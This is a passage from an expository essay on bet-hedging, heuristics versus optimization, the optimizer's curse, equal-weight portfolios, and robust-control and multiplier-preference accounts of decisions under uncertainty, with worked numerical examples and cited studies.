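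The experiment shows that selection can quickly produce a hedge in a population that has none, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Switchers are normally at a disadvantage because they keep producing offspring that do not suit present conditions. Rainey and colleagues argue that founding each round from a single colony removed this disadvantage, since a lineage needed only one survivor of the right kind, but they call the evidence for this suggestive, not conclusive. In later simulations by Libby and Rainey, switchers could spread even if the forms they switched to performed poorly, because the rule selected for looking different. Dormant seeds in a seed bank, by contrast, are useful because they can survive a drought.

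Rainey and colleagues described firm experimental evidence for bet-hedging as scant in 2011, and Calvo and colleagues noted in 2024 that debate about the strength of the evidence continued. The case is better for seeds, where Abley, Goswami and Locke (2024), in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, conclude that ecological studies provide evidence that selection favoured variable germination times as a hedge.

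### Small populations and short contests

The geometric mean determines which strategy wins in a very large population over a very long time, but a small population can die out before then. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (July 2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated evolution in such populations. Their organisms come in two forms. The fast form reproduces quickly in good conditions and dies quickly in harsh ones, while the slow form reproduces and dies at low rates. Parents pass on their strategy, which is the probability that each offspring will be the fast form, with occasional mutations.

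Long-run growth was fastest when about 80% of offspring were fast, but the risk of extinction was lowest when almost none were. In populations of at most 100, the proportion of fast offspring evolved to somewhere between these two values. Larger populations moved towards the 80% that maximizes growth, and smaller ones towards the proportion that minimizes extinction risk. The same pattern appeared with a different kind of mutation and with a second pair of forms, each specialized for one environment.

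In harsh conditions a population shrinks by a constant proportion per unit of time, so a larger one takes longer to disappear. It goes extinct only if a harsh spell outlasts this time, and longer spells are rarer. In the paper's approximation, the effect of a small growth advantage increases exponentially with population size, while the risk of extinction falls only as a power of it. In large populations, the growth advantage therefore outweighs the risk of extinction.

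Some of the caution in small populations arose because cautious populations survived longer, rather than because cautious strategies beat their rivals. Whenever a population died out, the simulation started a new one and kept recording, so strategies that kept their populations alive longer filled more of the record. Biologists who study living populations also see a selected sample, because the reckless populations have died out.

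Time matters as well as size. In the seed-bank example, a plant whose seeds all germinate has an even chance of leading the hedger after one year, by 4 seeds to 2. After three years, its chance of leading is one in eight. When strategies are more alike, the lead can keep changing for much longer. In simulations by Tal and Tran, the last change of lead between the growth-maximizing strategy and a more cautious one could come after about 500 generations.

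Tal and Tran also found that no single strategy is always the most likely to be ahead of a given rival at a given date. They then looked for an equilibrium, in which neither of two competing lineages could do better by changing its strategy alone. With randomly varied starting sizes and a low risk of extinction, the growth-maximizing strategy was the only one that both lineages could play in equilibrium, however short the contest. The geometric mean is therefore more useful over short periods than you would expect from its derivation.

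Frank says the slogan that selection maximizes the geometric mean misleads about as often as it helps, because a type's success also depends on how common it is. In a crowded population, a common type that has a good year mostly displaces its own members, while a rare type mostly displaces others. Suppose one type's reproductive success has a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 0.2, while another's is always exactly 1. The variable type has a lower geometric mean, about 0.95, but on Frank's approximation its share still tends to rise when it makes up less than a quarter of the population and to fall when it makes up more. Over the long run, the steadier type is still more likely to take over. The calculation assumes that all members of a type have good and bad years together, since risks that strike individuals separately largely average out.

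Calvo and colleagues found conditions that favour risk-taking over hedging. In their model, a single mutant enters a population of fixed size, and its descendants either take over or die out. The residents do equally well in two environments, while the mutant does better than the residents in one and worse in the other. When the mutant was worse on average and the environment changed slowly, roughly once in ten generations, greater variation in its performance between environments improved its chances of taking over, even if that variation lowered its average further. A favourable period could last long enough for the mutant's descendants to replace the residents.

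When the environment changed with almost every birth, good periods were too short for the mutant to exploit, and reducing the variation in its reproductive success did not help. Hedging helped when the environment changed more slowly and the mutant already did better than the residents on average, though the gain was small in the researchers' example.

The population in this model cannot die out, because every death makes room for a birth. The model therefore leaves out the risk of extinction, which favoured caution in the small populations studied by Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues. In nature, a risk-taking type could take over its population during a long run of good conditions, leaving only risk-takers when conditions next turn bad.

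## The view that simple rules beat optimization when estimates are poor

The seed-bank example gave the odds of a good year, so the best germination fraction could be calculated. Agents usually have to estimate such numbers from a short record, and any estimate contains some noise. Advocates of simple rules argue that a rule that ignores much of the data can do better than an optimizer, because the optimizer treats this noise as information.

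### Less information, better predictions

Herbert Simon wanted a model of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this account, a simple rule might still give up some accuracy to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) go further in *Homo Heuristicus*, arguing that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one even when gathering and processing information takes no effort.

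Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using this rule checks clues one at a time, such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team, starting with the clue that has most often pointed to the right answer. At the first clue on which the cities differ, the person picks the city it favours and ignores the remaining clues. An older rule, tallying, counts the clues in favour of each city and gives them all the same weight. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, calculates the weights that best fit the known cases.

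Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the three methods on 20 tasks, such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression was the most accurate on the cases the methods were fitted to, but on average both simple rules predicted new cases more accurately. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the city task. Take-the-best was at least as accurate as the others when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and less accurate when they learned from more. But the test included the cities used for learning, which favoured methods that memorize. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size. The competing methods all dated from the early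 1990s or before, so the result is weak evidence about current machine learning.

### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across many samples. Variance is how much the method's predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is randomness in the outcome, which no method can predict.

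Suppose a quantity's true value is 1, and someone measures it once with a standard error of 2. They estimate the quantity by multiplying the measurement by a weight *w*. The estimate's squared bias is (1 − *w*)² and its variance is 4*w*².

| Weight on the measurement | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
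| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Always answering 0 does better than trusting the measurement completely, even though the measurement is right on average. Complete trust does better when the instrument is more precise. With a standard error of 0.5, complete trust has an expected squared error of 0.25.

Simple curves can also predict better than complex ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Polynomials of higher degree, which have more adjustable numbers, always fitted the sample better, but those of degree 4 best predicted the temperatures on other days. In a test with artificial data whose true pattern was a cubic curve, a quadratic predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the latter can match a cubic.

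Whether a simple rule works therefore depends on where someone uses it, an idea that Gigerenzer and Brighton call ecological rationality. Early studies found that tallying did well when the clues predicted the outcome only moderately and overlapped with one another, and when there were no more than ten cases per clue. Gigerenzer and Brighton also compared take-the-best, which saves effort by ignoring how clues overlap, with a version that takes the overlap into account. The plain version did better in an artificial environment where every clue was closely tied to the outcome. It did worse in one where the clues were unrelated to each other, even though it had no bias there. Nearly all of the difference in both cases came from variance.

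Faster computers would help Simon's chess player, who cannot examine enough positions, but they would do much less for someone with 30 temperature readings, who lacks data.

### The optimizer's curse

Noisy estimates cause a further problem when an agent picks the option that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is probably overestimated, even if every estimate is right on average, because an error in an option's favour makes it more likely to rank first.

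Suppose that several options are all worth exactly zero, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest estimate is then just the largest error, which averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Considering more options therefore raises the highest estimate, on average, without raising the true value of the option chosen. The same problem can also arise when developers optimize an AI system against a learned estimate of human approval.

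The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, because a clearly superior option can rank first even if its own value isn't overestimated. Smith and Winkler confirmed this in a 2007 correction to their figures.

Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Suppose the true values of options of this kind have mean *m* and variance τ², and an estimate *x* has error variance σ². If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives

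adjusted value = *m* + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] · (*x* − *m*)

When all options have the same true value, τ² is zero, so every adjusted value is *m* and the expected disappointment disappears. Suppose instead that *m* is zero, the true values also have a standard deviation of one, and there are ten options. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but the option with that estimate is worth only 1.09 on average. The formula corrects this exactly by halving every estimate.

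Shrinking estimates can change which option ranks first when some estimates are more reliable than others, whereas halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose options are typically worth 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Option A has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 3, and option B has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 1. Shrinking both estimates toward 5, the less reliable one more heavily, gives 6.5 for A and 7.4 for B, so B now ranks higher. Smith and Winkler call such adjustments "disciplined skepticism".

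This still maximizes expected value, and it works only as well as the prior, the assumed distribution of true values. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior's typical value and spread from the whole group of options. With only a few options, though, that estimate is noisy too.

### Equal division against optimized portfolios

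Investment provides the best-known test of these ideas. In 1952, Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares only about the average and variance of returns should divide money among risky assets. The best proportions are

**w** ∝ Σ⁻¹**μ**

where **μ** lists the assets' expected returns above the risk-free rate and Σ contains their variances and covariances. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 25 averages and 325 variances and covariances. The simplest alternative, called the 1/N rule, puts an equal share into each asset and requires no estimates at all.

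Small estimation errors can produce absurd portfolios. *1/N*, a 2006 draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, describes two assets that both return 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimization formula recommends putting 635% of the money into it and shorting the second by 535%. The true expected return is still 8%, but the volatility rises to about 26%.

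*Optimal versus naive diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 portfolio models with equal division on seven datasets of monthly returns for groups of assets such as US industries and national stock indexes. Some models shrank the estimated returns, ignored them altogether or banned bets against assets. No model consistently beat equal division on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), the sure return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required.

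The draft shows how much the plain optimizer lost through poor estimates, though some of the draft's results differ from the published ones. Each month, the researchers fitted the optimizer to the previous 120 months and recorded its return in the next month. They also calculated how well it would have done with estimates from the entire record, including later months.

| Monthly Sharpe ratio | Optimizer with hindsight | Optimizer using past data | Equal division |
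|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US portfolios by firm size and valuation, with four market factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Optimizing with hindsight would have done far better than equal division. When the optimizer had only past data, the share it assigned to one international index varied between −80,009% and +256,461%.

Shrinking the estimated returns towards a common value helped only slightly. One Bayesian model moved them between 31% and 66% of the way, which still left the estimates with too much influence. The researchers inferred that a portfolio based on the maxmin rule, which guards against the worst plausible estimates, would not beat equal division either, because it mixes the plain optimized portfolio with the one that has the lowest estimated variance, and both performed poorly.

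How much data would the optimizer need? If the investor already knows the covariances, the draft's analysis gives a simple answer. Let *S* be the highest achievable Sharpe ratio and *E* that of equal division. With *N* assets, the optimizer wins on average once the number of months exceeds

*N* / (*S*² − *E*²)

With Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, which resemble those of the US stock market, the optimizer needs about 3,090 months of data for 25 assets. When the investor also estimated the covariances, it needed more than 3,000 months, or 250 years, for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months for 50. But with Sharpe ratios of 0.40 and 0.20, a little over 200 months would be enough for 25 assets. The optimizer therefore does best when there are few assets, the records are long and equal division is far from the best portfolio.

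Gigerenzer has popularized the figure of five hundred years for 50 assets. *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, by Collins, quotes him adding that even then the same stocks would have to exist. DeMiguel and colleagues were more cautious and presented equal division as a benchmark rather than as advice.

### Later attempts to beat equal division

Equal division may owe much of its success to the structure of stock markets. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, consider a market in which each stock's return depends on one common factor and on risks specific to that stock. In an equal portfolio of many stocks, the specific risks largely cancel, leaving only the common factor, which is the best investment available. In their simulations, equal division achieved 95% of the best possible Sharpe ratio with 25 assets and 99% with 100. Real stocks don't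 fit this model perfectly, but they fit it closely enough that equal division happens to be near the optimum.

Yuan and Zhou also beat equal division by mixing it with the portfolio of lowest estimated variance, using 30 years of data to choose the proportions. For 20 portfolios of US stocks grouped by firm size, the mixture had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.92, against 0.72 for equal division. The advantage disappeared with 100 portfolios, and shorter records were not enough even with few portfolios. Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size*, limit the estimation problem by choosing how many assets to hold before optimizing the proportions. Their portfolios did better than those the same methods produced using every available asset.

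More information can help too. When Yuan and Zhou combined equal division with portfolios that neural networks chose using data on individual firms, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.52 to as much as 1.26. When they excluded the smallest companies, the best figure was 1.08. They warn that such gains may fade, as many known patterns in stock returns have.

Two broader tests give equal division more support. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original study with data up to 2023. Alternative strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from five in the original study. Chance would produce about seven if all the strategies were equally good. No strategy beat equal division on every dataset. With all past data instead of the last ten years, the plain optimizer had a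 higher Sharpe ratio than equal division on US industries (0.39 against 0.22) but a lower one on US sectors (0.12 against 0.22).

Choosing which datasets to report can also make a new method look better than it is. Li's *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* tested 13 rules on 6,000 sampled datasets. Each rule's inventors had reported that it beat equal division. None beat it consistently, and significant wins occurred in at most 10% of the datasets. Claims to have found a better rule can therefore be subject to a version of the optimizer's curse.

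There is strong evidence that simple rules beat plain optimization when data records are short. There is much weaker evidence that they beat regularized optimization, which limits how much noisy estimates can change the result. Regularized methods can beat simple rules when there are few assets and decades of data, but nobody has found one that does so reliably across datasets.

### A strong prior in disguise

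Defenders of optimization reply that a good simple rule contains hidden knowledge. An investor who was certain that all assets had the same expected return, variance and correlations would calculate that equal shares were optimal. On this view, equal division wins because its built-in assumption is nearly true.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2017) gives this reply a mathematical form. They extended two kinds of regression that penalize large weights, and showed that the resulting Bayesian models turn into tallying and take-the-best as their priors become infinitely strong. In all their simulations, models with priors of intermediate strength did better than the extremes. They conclude that it is better to give information less weight than to ignore it. Because their Bayesian account also led to better rules, it carries more weight than an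 after-the-fact argument that a rule was optimal, which someone can usually make for any rule by finding a suitable prior.

Supporters of simple rules can answer that nobody had to compute the prior. A baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the player reaches the right spot without estimating the ball's speed, the wind or the spin. A statistician could describe this habit as a set of assumptions about how balls fly, but the player needs neither the assumptions nor the calculation. Selection can likewise preserve a rule that suits its environment even if no agent knows why it works.

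Finding the best intermediate weight can also be difficult. In the measurement example, a weight of 0.2 beat ignoring the measurement, but a weight of 0.5 did worse than ignoring it. Any weight between 0 and 0.4 would have been an improvement, so a rough idea of the instrument's precision was enough. Someone without a rough idea might do better to ignore the measurement.

The drawback of a fixed rule is that it cannot adjust to evidence. A Bayesian model with a prior of finite strength gradually gives the data more weight as they accumulate, but an investor committed to equal division would still divide the money equally after five hundred years of clear evidence against it.

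### When satisficing wins and when it loses

Satisficing mainly saves the cost of search. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and examining one costs 2. On average, a satisficer who takes the first offer worth at least 80 examines five offers, accepts one worth 90, and is left with 80 after search costs. Someone who examines 20 offers and takes the best gets one worth about 95 on average, but is left with about 55. Examining six offers, the best fixed number, leaves about 74.

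In this example, a maximizer who included the cost of search would also choose a standard of 80. A satisficer doesn't need to set it at exactly 80, because any standard from about 57 to 90 beats examining a fixed number of offers. Setting it too high is much riskier than setting it too low. A standard of 95 leaves 57.5 after search costs, and with a standard of 99 the search costs about 100 more than the offer is worth. The satisficer therefore has a reason to adjust the standard with experience, which Simon's idea allows.

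Including the effort of thinking in the calculation is harder. Savage noticed that his axioms would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the effort outweighed the prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suspected that a theory allowing for such effort would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. A satisficer avoids the problem by stopping at a good-enough answer without first proving that more thought isn't worth the effort.

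Satisficers are still subject to the optimizer's curse, however. Suppose all options are worth zero and the estimates have errors of one unit. A satisficer who takes the first option with an estimate above 0 overestimates its value by 0.80 on average, and one who requires an estimate above 1 overestimates it by 1.53. But this error depends on the satisficer's standard, so unlike the maximizer's error, it does not keep growing as more options become available.

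Satisficing loses when an agent can compare all the options easily and accurately. If examining offers took no time or effort, taking the best of 20 would yield 95 on average, while a standard of 80 would yield about 90. Small shortfalls like this can matter a great deal under selection. A lineage that grows 1% faster per generation than its rival increases 2.7-fold relative to it over 100 generations, unless the search for that extra 1% exposes it to larger losses. Evolutionary simulations of decision rules can test this trade-off.

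## The view that robust behaviour is maximization under uncertainty

Two kinds of hedging can be described as maximization. The best seed bank maximizes expected utility if utility is the logarithm of the number of descendants, and an investor who divides money equally acts like a Bayesian with a very strong prior. Control engineers and economists have worked out a similar description for an agent that has one model of the world and suspects that the model is slightly wrong. If such descriptions always exist, the dispute between maximizers and hedgers may be only about words.

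### Putting a price on distrust

Suppose an agent has a best guess P about the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. The agent considers every alternative distribution Q, but the further Q is from P, the less seriously the agent takes it. The usual measure of this distance is relative entropy:

R(Q‖P) = Σ Q(*s*) · log[Q(*s*)/P(*s*)]

It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. An agent with multiplier preferences values an option at

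V = min over Q of { Σ Q(*s*) · *u*(*s*) + θ · R(Q‖P) }

The number θ measures trust in P. When θ is high, only alternatives close to P matter, and when it is infinite, the rule is ordinary expected utility maximization.

The agent doesn't have to search through all the alternatives, because the minimum has a simple formula:

V = −θ · log E_P[exp(−*u*/θ)]

Here E_P is the average under P. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. Write Z for the average of exp(−*u*/θ) under P, and define a new distribution that shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones:

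Q\*(*s*) = P(*s*) · exp(−*u*(*s*)/θ) / Z

Taking logarithms gives *u*(*s*) = −θ log Z − θ log[Q\*(*s*)/P(*s*)]. Substituting this for *u*(*s*) in the expression to be minimized turns it into

−θ log Z + θ · R(Q‖Q\*)

The second term is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q\*. The minimum is therefore −θ log Z, and Q\* is the worst-case model.

A gamble with an even chance of 0 or 10 has a mean of 5. With θ = 5, Z is (1 + e⁻²)/2, or about 0.568, and the gamble is worth about 2.83. Under the worst-case model, the probability of getting 0 is 88% and expected utility is 1.19. The penalty for moving away from even odds adds 1.64, which brings the total to 2.83.

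| θ | Value of the gamble | Worst-case chance of getting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 2.83 | 88% |
| 20 | 4.38 | 62% |
| 100 | 4.88 | 52% |
| Infinite | 5.00 | 50% |

When θ is large, the value is close to the mean minus variance/(2θ). The geometric mean has a similar approximation, with the variance divided by twice the mean.

Because the logarithm is an increasing function, ranking options by V is the same as ranking them by the average of −exp(−*u*/θ) under P. This average is an expected utility with the original probabilities and a more concave utility function, which levels off faster as outcomes improve. An agent that fears its model is wrong can therefore make the same choices as one that trusts the model completely but dislikes risk more.

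### From control engineering to economics

The exponential formula began as a way to make controllers avoid risk. In *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, Chapman and Smith (2021) trace it to Howard and Matheson, who in 1972 optimized an exponential criterion for systems with finitely many states. In 1973 Jacobson applied it to linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Peter Whittle later extended the theory to systems that the controller can only partly observe.

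According to Biswas and Borkar's *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (2023), Jacobson also found that his problem was equivalent to a game in which one player steers the system and the other chooses disturbances to make it perform badly. In the late 1980s, Glover and Doyle connected risk-sensitive control with H-infinity control, a branch of robust control that limits how strongly disturbances can affect a system. Engineers who wanted to avoid risk had therefore arrived at designs closely related to those of engineers who distrusted their models.

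Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the idea into economics. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) reports that in Jacobson's setting a risk-sensitive controller and a robust one follow exactly the same decision rule. An ordinary maximizer that believes the worst-case model follows it too.

They use the example of a household that saves out of an uncertain income to show the problem this creates for an observer. A household that fears its income forecast is wrong saves more than one that trusts its forecast. In their example, based on post-war US data, a trusting but more patient household follows the same saving plan as the fearful one. The trusting household's discount factor, the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one, is 0.9995, compared with 0.9971 for the fearful household. An economist who saw only the savings could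 not tell whether they came from caution or patience. But the two households would value risky future payments differently, so the economist might be able to tell them apart using asset prices.

Other evidence can also favour one description over another. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a parameter for how much a household distrusts its income model. With an annual discount factor of 0.96 and logarithmic utility, a value of 1 is equivalent to a relative risk aversion of 26. Someone that averse to risk would pay about 7.5% of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it. If people refuse to pay that much when they know the odds, distrust explains their saving better than risk aversion does.

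### The axiom behind multiplier preferences

Multiplier preferences are a special case of variational preferences. An agent with variational preferences also looks for the worst case, but the penalty for moving away from the best guess can take almost any form. The maxmin rule is another special case, with no penalty inside the set of plausible distributions and an infinite penalty outside it.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proved that one extra axiom, Savage's sure-thing principle, singles out multiplier preferences within this family. Under this principle, if two options give the same result whenever some event fails to happen, the choice between them must not depend on what that result is. The theorem also requires a technical continuity condition and at least three separate events that matter to the agent.

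Surprisingly, the sure-thing principle leads to this one entropy penalty, even though its statement doesn't involve entropy. Together with the other axioms, it implies that the agent averages some function φ of utility. Variational preferences also require that adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged. Only an exponential φ meets both conditions, or a linear φ if the agent trusts its model completely. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) proves a corresponding theorem for statisticians who distrust their models.

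Strzalecki's result depends on bets that involve known odds as well as unknown ones. If all bets are purely subjective, meaning that each state of the world leads to a definite prize and no probabilities are given, an observer can recover only the combined function −exp(−*u*/θ), not *u* and θ separately. Strzalecki's lecture slides on the theorem describe two agents that rank every purely subjective bet in the same way. One has a utility equal to the payout *z* and θ = 1, and the other has utility −exp(−*z*) and trusts its model completely. Conversely, anyone who maximizes a utility function with an upper limit could equally be a distrustful agent with any value of θ.

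The two descriptions predict different valuations when the odds are known. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture that the agent guesses is even. A bet on red pays 10 if it wins and nothing otherwise. A distrustful agent with θ = 5 and utility equal to the payout values the bet at 5 on the first urn, where it knows the odds, and at 2.83 on the second. A trusting agent with the more concave utility function values both bets at 2.83. If both agents learn that half the balls in the second urn are red, only the distrustful agent raises its valuation, to 5.

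Ordinary expected utility, which assigns one probability to each event and one utility to each prize, fits the distrustful agent's choices within either urn but not its choices about both urns taken together. The translation therefore works for one source of uncertainty at a time, and fails when the agent compares sources it trusts to different degrees.

### Averaging over models

A related rule, smooth ambiguity, extends the translation to an agent with several models. The agent gives each model a probability, calculates an option's expected utility under each, applies a concave function to the results, and takes their probability-weighted average. The concave function gives extra weight to models where the option does badly. Hansen and Sargent explain in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that if the function is exponential, the result is a multiplier preference with models in place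 of states.

This rule can produce the usual choices about Ellsberg's three-colour urn from a single probability distribution. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the 60 unknown balls are all red or all yellow, and let θ be 5.

| Bet | Expected utility if all red | Expected utility if all yellow | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 6.67 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 10 | 5.63 |
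| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The smooth-ambiguity agent prefers black to red, and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single probability distribution over the three colours can produce that pattern. For this agent, a state is the mixture in the urn instead of the colour of the ball, and an outcome is a chance of winning, with its own utility. An ordinary maximizer would average the two mixtures, conclude that red has a one-in-three chance, and be indifferent between red and black. Whether the smooth-ambiguity agent counts as a maximizer depends on whether a chance of winning may count as an outcome.

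Hansen and Sargent add that this formula expresses doubt about how likely each model is, not about the models themselves. An agent can have both kinds of doubt. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) presents a theory of agents that hold several models and fear that none is correct. Hashidate studies a version with two trust parameters, one for the models and one for the weights on them.

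Hashidate proves that the two doubts merge into a single multiplier preference if and only if the two parameters are equal. Suppose an investor has θ = 10 for the models and θ = 2 for the weights, and has two forecasts that give the same chance of a normal year but split the rest differently between a boom and a crash. When the stakes are small, the investor is as cautious as someone with θ = 10 when betting on a normal year, but as cautious as someone with θ = 3.3 when betting on a boom, if half of that bet's variance comes from the difference between the forecasts. No single trust parameter and best guess can represent both bets. The exact translation therefore covers a special case of distrust, though one that is very convenient for calculation.

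### Which agent has the logarithmic utility?

Hedging against bad years can be described with similar mathematics. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) shows that an agent maximizing the growth of its wealth is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function matches how wealth grows. The function is logarithmic when gains multiply and linear when they add up. On this account, the utility function reflects the environment more than the agent's tastes.

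In the seed-bank example, the lineage is the maximizer, not the seed. A seed that germinates leaves two descendants on average, while one that stays dormant leaves 0.9. A seed that maximized its own expected offspring would always germinate, but the best plan for the lineage keeps almost two thirds of the seeds dormant. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) similarly separates the population from its members. It finds the mix of individual preferences that makes a population grow fastest and compares it with every possible pattern of choices, including those that no set of preferences could produce. A population can behave like a single maximizer even if its members have different preferences.

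A more cautious plant shows how little the behaviour reveals. Suppose it follows the multiplier rule with θ = 1, takes even odds of a good year as its best guess, and counts the logarithm of its growth factor as utility. It then germinates about 16% of its seeds, instead of the 35% that maximizes growth. At least three descriptions fit this plan equally well:

- The plant has logarithmic utility and distrusts the even odds.
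- It trusts the even odds, and its utility is minus one divided by the growth factor.
- It has logarithmic utility and believes that 65% of years are bad.

Selection acts only on the number of seeds, so describing the cautious plan as maximization rather than robustness doesn't change which lineage wins. If good and bad years really are equally likely, the cautious lineage grows 2.8% a year and loses to one that grows 7.8%. If 65% of years are bad, the cautious lineage shrinks by 6% a year and the other by about 10%.

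The small populations simulated by Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues evolved strategies more cautious than the one with the fastest growth. To still count this as maximization, one has to replace the logarithm with a utility function that depends on population size.

### Least favourable priors

Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities can still choose the option with the best worst case. This minimax rule can also be seen as maximization, because a classic result in statistics is that, under fairly general conditions, it gives the best expected result under some probability distribution. That distribution is called the least favourable prior, and it is the one an opponent would pick to keep the agent's expected result as low as possible.

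A farmer divides a field between rice and sorghum. A field of rice earns 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while a field of sorghum earns 2 in a wet year and 6 in a dry one. The farmer plants 29% of the field with rice, which earns 4.29 in either kind of year. Every other division earns less in one of them. The least favourable prior is a 43% chance of a wet year. At that chance both crops earn 4.29 on average, so every division is equally good, including the farmer's. An observer could conclude that the farmer maximizes expected profit and believes that 43% of years are wet.

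Suppose the price of rice doubles, so that a field of it earns 20 in a wet year. The minimax farmer plants *less* rice, 17% of the field, because a smaller area is now enough to balance wet and dry years. The least favourable chance of a wet year falls to 25%. A maximizer who still believed the chance was 43% would plant only rice. To keep describing the farmer as a maximizer, an observer has to say that the higher price of rice lowered the farmer's estimate of the chance of a wet year from 43% to 25%.

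The shifting prior can also depend on data. Hansen and Sargent discuss a method by Ho in which the worst-case prior typically changes with the signal a statistician receives. They warn that this dependence can lead to inadmissible decisions, meaning some other rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

The worst-case model also changes from bet to bet under multiplier preferences. If the agent takes the other side of the even gamble, the 88% probability moves to the other outcome. But one fixed probability distribution and one fixed, more concave utility function still reproduce all the agent's choices among purely subjective bets. The maxmin rule has no such substitute in general, because it permits the usual choices about Ellsberg's urn, which violate the sure-thing principle.

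### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

A mirror image of the entropy formula covers satisficing. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), an agent starts with habitual probabilities of choosing each option and can shift them towards better options by thinking. It maximizes expected utility minus θ times the relative entropy between its new and old probabilities, so more thinking carries a larger penalty.

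Suppose the agent has two options, worth 0 and 10, that it picks equally often by habit, and θ is again 5. The best plan is to choose the better option 88% of the time. The agent can do this by drawing an option at random and always accepting the one worth 10. If it draws the one worth 0, it accepts it with a probability of 13.5% and otherwise draws again. The paper interprets its model as this kind of random satisficing, which makes a satisficer a maximizer that takes the effort of thinking into account.

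But someone has to work out the right amount of thinking. In the earlier search example, with offers between 0 and 100 and a cost of 2 for each one examined, the best standard was 80. That figure *s* comes from setting the expected gain from one more offer equal to its cost:

(100 − *s*)² / 200 = 2

To solve this problem, the searcher must know the range of offers, how common each value is and what a search costs. Finding these things out takes effort. Deciding whether that effort is worthwhile is a second optimization problem, which generally needs more information than the first. Solving the second problem also takes effort, which raises a third, and so on, so an agent that insisted on justifying every step would never start searching.

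Real agents end this regress by using a rule they have not shown to be optimal, much as a baseball player relies on the angle of gaze to catch a ball. If selection has tuned the rule well, "satisficing is optimal search" may correctly describe the result, but it is a poor account of how the agent decides.

### When everything is a maximizer

All these translations adjust the utility function, the probabilities, the states or the outcomes to make the behaviour fit. With enough freedom, they can fit any behaviour, even that of the machine that only twitches. If each outcome includes the option chosen, such as "winning 10 by betting on red", an observer can give the highest utility to whatever the agent picks. Even the taxi passenger with circular preferences counts as a maximizer if "arriving in San Francisco from Berkeley" and "arriving in San Francisco from San Jose" are different outcomes.

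This triviality objection applies to some serious theories. *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference* (2022) proposes that selection leads people to maximize a geometric mean of something like fitness. The formula includes an "attention degree", which can differ between situations for the same person. The paper explains the Allais choices, which no single utility function fits, entirely by a change in this number. Without a measure of attention that is independent of the choices, the theory could explain the opposite choices equally well.

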